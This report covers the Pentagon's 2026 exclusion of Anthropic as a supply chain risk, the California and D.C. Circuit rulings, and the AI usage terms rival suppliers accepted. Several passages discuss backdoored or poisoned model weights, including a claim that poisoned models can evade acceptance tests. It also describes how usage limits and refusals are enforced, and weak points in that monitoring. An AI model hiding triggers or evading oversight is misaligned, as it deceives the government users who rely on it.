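The United States ordinarily excludes bad contractors, domestic or foreign, through suspension or debarment, typically for fraud, a conviction or serious failure to perform. A debarment usually lasts no more than three years, while a suspension is temporary and applies during an investigation. The federal court for the Northern District of California noted that the rules also bar a debarred company from most subcontracts above $45,000, except those for off-the-shelf commercial products. That exception could apply to a model sold to everyone on the same terms.

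The government debars companies mainly for what they have done, but it can use the supply chain laws to exclude a supplier because of what someone might do. There is therefore little basis for debarring a developer that has performed every contract honestly, even if a rival state could give it orders. Trade associations argued in a brief published by TechNet (2026) that the Pentagon had effectively debarred Anthropic without the process that debarment requires.

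### Use before 2026

Agencies debar hundreds of companies and people every year, but the public record shows little use of the supply chain powers before 2026. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, calls section 4713 "rarely used", and no earlier use of section 3252 has been publicly confirmed. Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026), in *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"*, write that the Pentagon had used section 3252 against Kaspersky and Huawei, but they cite no source, and the well-documented bans on both companies rest on other laws. Because a secretary can limit disclosure, some uses may be unknown outside the government.

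The first published order under the 2018 act came almost seven years after Congress passed the law. The Director of National Intelligence excluded Acronis, which PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* describes as a Swiss-based cybersecurity company, from all purchases by the intelligence agencies and ordered the removal of its products from their systems. Wiley's *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains and National Security* (2025) dates the order to 15 September 2025, with an "active date" of 11 July. Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) says the order was published on 18 September and has no end date.

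The government gave its reasons only to Acronis, in a separate notice, so outsiders could not judge whether the order was justified. The order covered only intelligence work, but within days the General Services Administration, which runs shared purchasing for the government, also removed Acronis products from its online catalogue. Mayer Brown describes the Pentagon's action against Anthropic six months later as the first supply chain risk designation of an American company.

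### The two definitions

Sections 3252 and 4713 both depend on the term "supply chain risk", but they define it differently. The differing words are in bold.

| Element | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might act | "**an adversary**" | "**any person**" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise **subvert**" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, **extract data**, or otherwise **manipulate**" |
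| At what stage | Design, integrity, manufacturing, production, distribution, installation, operation or maintenance | The same list, plus **disposition** and **retirement** |
| Of what | A national security system | **Almost any information technology** an agency buys |
| To what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise **degrade**" its function, use or operation | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise **manipulate**" its function, use or operation, **or the information on it** |

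Applying both laws to three hypothetical suppliers shows how much these words matter. Each supplier wants to sell the Pentagon a model that sorts intelligence reports, so both laws cover the purchase.

A developer might be based in a rival state whose law obliges companies to help its intelligence services. That state is an adversary in any ordinary sense, even if the company is not. Both laws concern risk, so the Pentagon need not show that the developer has ever tampered with anything, and a backdoor in the weights would clearly be an unwanted function. Section 4713 also mentions extracting data, which is relevant when the supplier's own servers process the prompts. The agency would still have to point to more than foreign ownership, but the duty to obey the rival state's orders is probably enough. A model that merely avoids subjects censored in its developer's country is a harder case.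 The developer has arguably manipulated the design, but omitting those subjects less clearly subverts or degrades a national security system.

A domestic company might download that developer's open weights and run them on a disconnected network, but the rival state could still have hidden something in the weights before publishing them. Both definitions cover that danger, because neither requires the supplier to be the one who tampers. If the danger is instead web text poisoned by an unknown author, the definition that covers any person would apply, but the one limited to an adversary might not. The Pentagon would also struggle to show that no milder measure would work, since it could ask the company to run different weights. If an agency downloaded the weights itself for free, there might be no purchase and no source to exclude under either law. A removal order could probably still cover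 the copy, because it applies to products on government systems.

A domestic developer with a usage policy is the hardest of the three cases. Suppose the policy forbids using its model to choose targets for attack, and the developer told the Pentagon so before signing and trained the model to refuse such requests. Section 3252 fits this case poorly. A company that argues over contract terms is an adversary only in the sense that any negotiating partner is. An announced refusal is not sabotage or malice, so the Pentagon would have to rely on the word "subvert", which normally suggests undermining something from within.

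The developer is clearly "any person" under section 4713, so the dispute is over the word "manipulate". If it just means to control something skilfully, then training a model manipulates its design, and a refusal can "deny" the government a use. Almost every software company would then qualify, since most licences forbid something, and the only limit on the agency would be that it must find its action necessary and no milder measure available. If "manipulate" takes its meaning from "sabotage" and "maliciously" earlier in the sentence, it covers only underhand interference. Congress attached "maliciously" to one item in the list, which may imply that the others need no malice. But if ordinary design choices were enough, there would have been little reason to mention sabotage. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical account by a technology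 trade association, explains that the D.C. Circuit chose the broad reading in September 2026, over a dissent.

If the developer instead puts its limit only in the contract, the model can still do the forbidden task and the developer has done nothing to its design. The Pentagon would then have to argue that the developer might retrain or withhold the next version in a dispute, and so manipulate the model's "maintenance" or "distribution". Neither definition specifies how likely that has to be.

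## Why did the Pentagon exclude Anthropic, and what did the courts decide?

The Pentagon made an argument of this kind about Anthropic in March 2026, relying on both section 3252 and section 4713. Anthropic sued over both decisions. In August a federal judge in California struck down the section 3252 designation, and in September the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 exclusion by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems unless the full D.C. Circuit rehears the case and reverses.

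### Two limits and an ultimatum

By the start of 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work allowed many uses, including the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision. According to the federal court for the Northern District of California, the dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal. The Pentagon wanted a term letting it and its contractors use the model "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

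From 4 December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei's reasons for limiting Claude's use were largely practical. He thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to deal with, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic also objected on principle, telling the court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

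In January Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put language allowing any lawful use into its AI contracts, and Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies. They met on 24 February. According to a later statement by Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns understandable, and said nothing about the model being unsafe or open to tampering. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the contract term or face either designation or compulsion under the Defense Production Act. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

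### Two posts and two designations

On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though he allowed agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. In the Truth Social post announcing the order, he called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, that would have stopped a caterer on an army base from using Claude for payroll.

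Civilian agencies began to comply within hours. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its shared AI service, and State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected an internal request to authorise Claude.

The legal paperwork followed the announcement. Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum on 2 March. Hegseth signed the determinations under sections 3252 and 4713 on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered all parts of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The Northern District of California dates that order to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news report based on the D.C. Circuit's opinion, gives 6 March.

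Michael was still negotiating on the morning of 4 March, when he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and Anthropic filed its two lawsuits on 9 March.

### The Pentagon's reasons

Michael's memorandum contains nearly all of the reasoning the government recorded at the time. He first argued that the Pentagon cannot see whether a model contains "hidden biases or backdoors", and that each new version gives the supplier another chance to change how the model behaves. An armed force that plans its operations around such a model therefore has to trust the company that trains it.

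All of that applies to every model supplier, but Michael's case against Anthropic rested on the company's conduct. He wrote that it sought "an operational veto" by insisting on terms stricter than the law. He also accused it of demanding a role in approving operational decisions, and later explained that he was referring to a meeting on 4 December at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Finally, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Michael wrote that this raised "material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working. According to Bot Mutiny, news reports that Anthropic put into the record identified the operation as the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the contractor as Palantir.

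The phone call is the most persuasive of these points, because an officer who has to ask a company for permission during an operation has a real problem even if the company always says yes. When the D.C. Circuit heard the case in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, also warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A supplier with two limits this year might have five next year, when the military would rely on the model for more of its work. Both statutes concern risk, so the Pentagon did not have to wait for any of this to happen.

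Michael also cited Anthropic's dealings with the press as a reason the risk had grown. This did little to support his security argument, and it later gave Anthropic some of its best evidence that the Pentagon was punishing it for speaking.

### What Anthropic could do to a deployed model

The memorandum's most serious claim was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The record does not support this. The court had sworn evidence that Anthropic cannot reach a model on an isolated network, and a description of how Claude Gov, the national security version, works. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the prompts or the scores. The company has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on Pentagon systems, so the two limits existed only in the contract. To change the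 model, Anthropic would have to train a complete replacement, which the cloud companies and the Pentagon would test before anyone installed it.

The government offered no contrary evidence, and its position changed. On 17 March Michael told the court it was reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from new versions. Government lawyers eventually said that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

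The remaining danger was a poisoned update. Anthropic said the Pentagon's own tests would catch planted vulnerabilities, and the government did not rebut this. The court was entitled to accept the claim, but it is too optimistic about what tests can catch. The poisoned models that Hu and colleagues built performed normally on standard tests, and a supplier determined to hide a trigger could probably get it past an acceptance test. However, the government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. To single out Anthropic, the government needed some reason to think the company would poison an update.

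The Pentagon could point to two incidents. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. This shows that training can deny a government a use it wants, but also that users notice refusals quickly. The other incident concerned the January raid. It is unclear from the record whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Before the designations, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the raid.

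### Judge Lin's ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial, because the two sides did not dispute the facts that mattered. She reviewed the president's order as the agencies carried it out, Hegseth's post, and the designation under section 3252.

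Lin first considered Hegseth's ban on all commerce with Anthropic, which the government's lawyers conceded no statute authorised. On the designation, she held that section 3252 concerns "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". Under that reading, a supplier does not become an adversary of the United States by asking awkward questions or refusing to give way in a negotiation, even if the Pentagon trusts it less as a result.

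The procedure was also faulty. Hegseth used standard wording for the required finding about milder measures, and he sent congressional committees six identical letters that discussed no alternatives. Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, wrote the risk assessment, although the Pentagon's regulations still required it to come from the under secretary for intelligence. Lin also concluded that the official reasons looked like a pretext, partly because Michael wrote his memorandum one business day after Hegseth had announced the outcome and the government later discussed cooperating with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos.

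Constitutional due process generally requires the government to tell a domestic company what it is accused of, and let it respond, before taking away its right to compete for federal work. Lin relied on *Hesai*, a nine-day-old D.C. Circuit decision about a company that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". An emergency can justify acting first and hearing the company afterwards, but Lin found none, because the Pentagon decides when to install a new version of Claude. With advance notice, Anthropic could have corrected the mistake about remote access before Hegseth relied on it.

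The free speech claim depended on the government's motive. Anthropic had to show that it had spoken on a matter of public concern, that the government's measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial reason for them. Lin found evidence of this motive in the wording of the two posts and in Michael's memorandum, where he described the risk as rising as the company talked to the press. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly, and Lin held that it had not proved this. The limits had been in force for two years without a recorded security concern, the private emails had stayed polite, and the first mention of a supply chain risk came after the dispute reached the newspapers.

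This is the most debatable part of the ruling. The Pentagon began insisting on the new term only in autumn 2025, so the two calm years before that are weak evidence of how it would have treated a quiet refusal. Hegseth's deadline also concerned the contract, and he didn't ask Anthropic to stop talking. But while a refused contract term explains why the Pentagon would drop a supplier, it doesn't explain why it would try to cut that supplier off from every company that sells anything to the military. The government didn't help its case at the July hearing, when Lin asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment and its lawyer was reluctant to answer yes or no.

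Lin set aside Hegseth's directive and the designation, granted a permanent injunction, and refused the government's request for a week's delay. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also ruled in favour of five agencies, including NASA, on a claim about unauthorised orders, because the record did not show that they had made final decisions. Under her ruling, the Pentagon can still stop using Claude by ordinary means.

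### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit (2026) was less receptive, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the Pentagon's AI supply during a war. The same three judges heard the full argument on 19 May. Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside the question of a kill switch, because the Pentagon would still have an unpredictable model. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

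Katsas wrote the majority opinion of 25 September, which Rao joined. The majority held that "manipulate" in section 4713 does not require a bad motive. It said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic argued that it had no kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber".

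The majority also accepted that no milder measure was reasonably available. The alternative was to examine every possible use of Claude by every prime contractor, and they thought Hegseth could exclude Anthropic outright to avoid the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of that review.

Hegseth had skipped the usual 30-day response period, claiming urgency. The majority held that any error was harmless because Anthropic could not show that an earlier chance to respond would have helped. The Pentagon had sent the company its supporting material on 19 March, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to reconsider. The majority also rejected the constitutional complaint about notice, reasoning that the need for speed justified a hearing afterwards.

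The reasoning on harmless error is hard to accept in full. Hegseth had publicly called his decision final on 27 February, which probably made him less likely to change his mind in June than he would have been before the announcement. The failure of the late appeal is therefore poor evidence that an early one would have failed too.

The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company because it refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of its advocacy.

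Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She took the narrow reading of "manipulate", in which the words around it limit it to acts that are intentionally subversive and deceptive. Congress did not mean the law to reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also pointed out that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. (The Clearinghouse's summary states that Henderson thought Anthropic did meet the definition, which is the opposite of what she wrote.)

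### Does enforcing a contract limit manipulate a product?

The majority's conclusion depends on four premises, and they are not equally strong.

It is beyond dispute that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. That is what training is for.

The majority then had to treat this shaping as manipulation, which is right only if manipulation doesn't require ill will. The phrase "so as to" deny a function suggests a purpose, but a purpose can be open and well meant, and Anthropic did intend to prevent two uses. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's words point to different threats. A reading this broad also covers OpenAI, Google and xAI, so the Secretary has to decide which developers' training is a concern.

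The third premise, that Anthropic might train a future version of its model to deny the Pentagon a lawful use, is the weakest, because the two limits were in the contract and not in the model. The fear isn't absurd, since Anthropic does train its models to refuse some requests and regards the limits as essential. But if it did this openly, the Pentagon could see the refusals in testing and decline the new version. The Pentagon would then be left with an ageing model, which is a real disadvantage, but one that any customer faces when a supplier stops selling a product it wants. If Anthropic did it in secret, that would be sabotage, and both statutes would clearly apply. The government has identified no concrete reason to expect sabotage beyond a loss of trust.

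Last, the majority had to find that no milder measure would work. That is doubtful for the Pentagon's own use of Claude, because the Pentagon could have stopped buying it, and Amodei had offered to help. The argument is stronger for contractors, which build Claude into products in ways the Pentagon may not know about. Tracing every use would be slow. Even so, the Pentagon could have confined the search to weapons and intelligence systems, where the two limits might have mattered.

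The majority treated Anthropic's insistence on the contract limit as evidence of what the company might do in training. They did not quite hold that the limit itself manipulates anything, and it doesn't. But the distinction makes little difference to a company negotiating a contract, because arguing for a limit provides that evidence.

### Defenders and critics

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, defended the Pentagon after the August ruling. He agreed with Lin that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review, and that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that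 Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, welcomed the D.C. Circuit's decision on similar grounds. These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but weaker reasons for a formal finding that Anthropic endangers national security, unless ordinary contract terms could not keep Claude out of contractors' products.

The critics do not divide neatly by party. In *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, published by the conservative American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) attacked officials for making flimsy security allegations and denouncing a company on social media. CCIA, the technology trade association, was more concerned about the September ruling, which it expects to leave contractors unsure what counts as a risk.

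Outside groups also filed friend-of-the-court briefs, which give judges the views of people who are not parties to the case. By 22 April the D.C. Circuit had received briefs for Anthropic from retired military leaders, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. Briefs for the government were not due until May. Many of Anthropic's supporters had interests of their own. The trade associations represent companies that sell to the government and could face the same treatment, and they told Lin that their members had already had contracts terminated and partnerships frozen. Self-interest is a less likely motive for the OpenAI and Google employees, because their companies stood to gain from Anthropic's removal.

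### How both rulings can stand

| Question | Judge Lin, section 3252 | D.C. Circuit, section 4713 | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the supplier be hostile? | Yes | No | The wording of the statutes |
| Did Hegseth deal properly with milder measures? | No, the record shows no real consideration of them | Yes, a clean break was reasonable | Mostly a disagreement, since both statutes require the same finding |
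| Was late notice acceptable? | No, there was no urgency | Yes, and any error was harmless | Partly the later exchange with Anthropic, partly a disagreement about urgency |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No | Partly the wider measures before Lin, partly a disagreement about motive |

The D.C. Circuit's ruling and Lin's do not conflict on the statutory definitions. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower wording of section 3252. Only the D.C. Circuit can review decisions under section 4713, so her ruling could not control the outcome there.

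The findings about speech are harder to reconcile. Lin found a retaliatory motive in the president's order and the ban on commerce, which only she reviewed. She also found one in the designation itself, which rested on the same memorandum by Michael. Her findings therefore conflict with the argument that the refused contract term explains the exclusion and that anger at Anthropic explains only the order and the ban. Both judgments can remain in force, because each binds the government only on the decision that court reviewed. But the two courts cannot both be right about why Hegseth acted on 3 March unless he had different reasons for the two designations he made that day.

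### What contractors may still do with Claude

A defence contractor may use Claude for private customers and for civilian agencies that allow it, but may not build Claude into the systems it supplies to the Pentagon. MeriTalk described roughly this position in April, after the first orders in the two cases, and the later rulings have not changed it much. Lin's judgment removed the ban on all commerce with Anthropic, and the D.C. Circuit's judgment left the exclusion from Pentagon work in place.

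Uses such as drafting a report or writing test code for a Pentagon contract fall in between. Government lawyers had accepted that section 3252 allows a contractor to write software with Claude Code, but section 4713 covers more. The D.C. Circuit approved the exclusion on the basis that contractors were integrating Claude into the department's information systems, and that reasoning may not cover a tool that stays on the contractor's own computers. The removal order is broader, because in it the chief information officer applied the ban to all contracts with defence companies and called for a matching term in every current and future contract. A contractor therefore has to read its own contracts, and the safest reading is that it should not use Claude for any Pentagon work.

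Some contractors may go further than the law requires. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. For a company that does both military and civilian work, dropping Claude may cost less than proving that it keeps Claude out of its military work.

Anthropic estimated in its own evidence that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. That estimate includes the government-wide ban and the ban on commerce, both of which Lin has since blocked, so the loss from the section 4713 exclusion alone should be smaller. But more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic to ask about the consequences of being associated with it,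 and the D.C. Circuit's ruling gives them no reason to worry less.

### The rehearing petition

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel, or the full D.C. Circuit, to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company called the questions exceptionally important and argued that the decision conflicts with earlier rulings, including Lin's. In the petition, Anthropic's lawyers contend that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that he skipped the notice Congress required. A week later, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the court to agree.

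The court had apparently not answered by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those reversals show that the court is willing to overturn such rulings, but they are less useful for estimating how likely it is to do so without a count of the similar rulings it left alone.

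The California case may also continue. In April the government appealed against Lin's temporary order to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported the day after Lin's final judgment that the government was expected to appeal against that judgment as well.

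A decision to rehear the D.C. case would not by itself let Claude back into Pentagon systems, because the court refused in April to suspend the exclusion. The exclusion might also remain if Anthropic wins only on notice. In *Hesai*, the D.C. Circuit found the Pentagon's procedure unfair but left Hesai on the list while the Pentagon reconsidered. To be sure of removing the exclusion, Anthropic probably has to win on the meaning of "manipulate" or on Hegseth's reason for acting.

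## May a supplier limit how a government uses its model?

In ordinary contracting, a company may propose any limits on how its product is used, and an agency may refuse to buy on those terms. Anthropic's lawsuits concern what the Pentagon may do to a supplier when the two sides can't agree on terms. They leave open which limits a government ought to accept, and whether those limits would remain effective once a model runs on a military network.

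### Contract, training and monitoring

A supplier can limit use in the contract, usually through its usage policy. The model can still perform the forbidden task, so the supplier has to detect a breach and then suspend the service or end the contract. The supplier can also train the model to refuse, which works without anyone monitoring use. Or it can run software beside the model that blocks or reports suspect requests, typically using classifiers (small models that sort prompts and answers into acceptable and suspect).

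All three work on servers the supplier controls. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after press reports that the unit used its cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft's standard terms forbid such surveillance, and it could enforce them because it ran the servers.

On a disconnected government network, refusals trained into the model are the only limits that work without the customer's help. The supplier can't see a breach of the contract, and it learns nothing from monitoring software unless someone passes on the alerts. If its limits exist only in the contract, it has almost no way to check on them except by asking. Anthropic was in this position with Claude Gov, and when one of its executives asked a contractor about the January raid, the Pentagon treated the question as a reason to distrust the company.

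### From bans to permission

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI under a program called Project Maven. Several employees resigned in protest, and the company let the contract lapse (Fortune, 2026). Google then promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. It dropped that promise in February 2025.

OpenAI banned all military use of its models until 2024, although TechRadar notes that the Pentagon could reach the same models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, which was not subject to OpenAI's policies. After lifting the ban, OpenAI signed a contract with Anduril, a maker of military drones and sensors. Meta's licence for its open-weight Llama models also excluded military uses. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors, and in 2025 it extended the exception to more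 American allies.

By mid-2025, when the Pentagon signed its agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the blanket bans were gone. The Pentagon's leaders next turned to the remaining limits, which covered particular uses.

### The January 2026 memorandum

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy, signed by Hegseth, that required the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The public record does not make clear whether the department ever issued a standard clause, and the known deals use several different phrases.

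Hegseth's order mainly targets limits in contracts. It addresses training only where he rules out models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and tells the chief digital and AI office to set benchmarks for "objectivity" within 90 days. A model that declines to plan an attack isn't obviously biased in that sense, though an official could argue that it is.

Hegseth also wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. He accepted the cost openly, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend.)

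*Governance as a "Blocker"* argues that the "any lawful use" term moves responsibility for managing risk to the government, while the same memorandum treats testing and contract review as obstacles. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, told WashingtonExec (2026) that under such a term "oversight becomes something the government must justify adding". The criticism is sound, because an agency that takes over from a supplier in deciding which uses are safe needs to do more testing, but the memorandum gives it less time.

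### What other suppliers accepted

xAI was the first to agree. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported on 23 February that the company had accepted the "all lawful use" standard, which gave the Pentagon a possible replacement for Claude four days before Hegseth's deadline to Anthropic. OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February, hours after that deadline, and published extracts in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Google followed in late April. The companies that signed in May agreed to supply classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

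| Deal | Permitted use | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans | Control of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February and March | "All lawful purposes" | The model may not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | No intentional surveillance, including with purchased data | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" |
| Google, April, as reported | "Any lawful government purpose" | The model "should not be used" for them without appropriate human oversight | The same wording, for mass surveillance | Google adjusts its settings at the government's request |
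| xAI, February | "All lawful use" | No published wording | No published wording | No published wording |
| Group of companies, May | "Lawful operational use" | No published wording | No published wording | No published wording |

OpenAI says one of its red lines is that its technology must not be used to direct autonomous weapons. The clause it published is narrower, because it applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites a Congressional Research Service analyst who explains that this does not require manual control. A person can assess the situation, decide to deploy the weapon, and leave it to operate by itself. Such a weapon could satisfy the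 directive, in which case the clause would not prohibit the use of OpenAI's model in it.

OpenAI therefore relies partly on where the model runs. It supplies the model only through the cloud and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a copy on the device itself. A drone that has lost its radio link would need one, but a model in a data centre can choose targets for weapons that are still connected. Google's reported wording covers this case, though less firmly, because it mentions target selection.

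The Pentagon can also rewrite its own policy. OpenAI says later changes would not loosen the contract, because it refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". The published extract only partly supports this. The sentence about testing gives the directive's date, January 2023, but the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" with no date. Another part of the contract may settle this, but neither side had released the full text when The Intercept (2026) asked for it in March. This began to matter in June, when President Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days.

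The first version of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which seemed to allow monitoring with some constraints. On 2 March the two sides strengthened the wording by adding a ban on deliberate tracking or monitoring, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the service. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave a gap, because an agency that studies foreigners can collect a great deal of information about Americans without intending to.

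Google has not published its terms. PYMNTS, citing The Information, quotes a clause saying that the model is not meant for, and "should not be used" for, domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". In contracts, "should" usually expresses a hope and "shall" a duty. The oversight condition may also apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case the clause does not rule out mass surveillance under proper supervision. The agreement reportedly gives Google no power to veto lawful government decisions. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) quotes Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, calling this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". More than 560 Google employees had signed a letter against such a deal, The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the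 Pentagon* reports, but this time the company went ahead.

OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. This is plausible for technical safeguards, because OpenAI runs and updates its own classifiers and has engineers with security clearances working alongside the users, whereas Anthropic could not see or stop anything on a classified network. The claim is more doubtful for the contract terms, because Anthropic's limits covered some acts that the law allows, while OpenAI's limit on weapons largely repeats rules the Pentagon already had.

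### The clause for civilian agencies

Civilian agencies buy AI under guidance from the White House budget office. In memorandum M-25-22 (April 2025), the office told them to favour American AI and avoid depending on one supplier. In M-26-04 (December 2025), it explained how to apply Trump's order against ideological bias in language models. The General Services Administration (GSA) then drafted a standard contract clause that drew on this policy, and released the draft on 6 March 2026, a week after Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

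GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government a licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The licence would have been irrevocable for the length of the contract, so a supplier could not have responded to a breach by withdrawing it. The clause would also have overridden any conflicting commercial terms, including a usage policy.

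GSA's draft also barred a system from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", which would have ruled out many filters. An "eyes off" rule let the supplier's staff read government data only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident, so they could seldom have checked a prompt that monitoring software had flagged. GSA stated that nobody would have to retrain a model, but this exception is hard to apply in practice. Developers train their models to follow company policy, so a trained refusal also comes from a discretionary policy. A contractor might therefore have been in breach because of a refusal that it had no duty to train out of the model.

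The company that signed the contract would have been responsible for all this even if someone else made the model. A small reseller of ChatGPT, for example, would in effect have guaranteed OpenAI's conduct. The contractor would also have been allowed to use only American AI, with no component that a foreign entity had developed or controlled, which raises the problem of how to decide where a model comes from.

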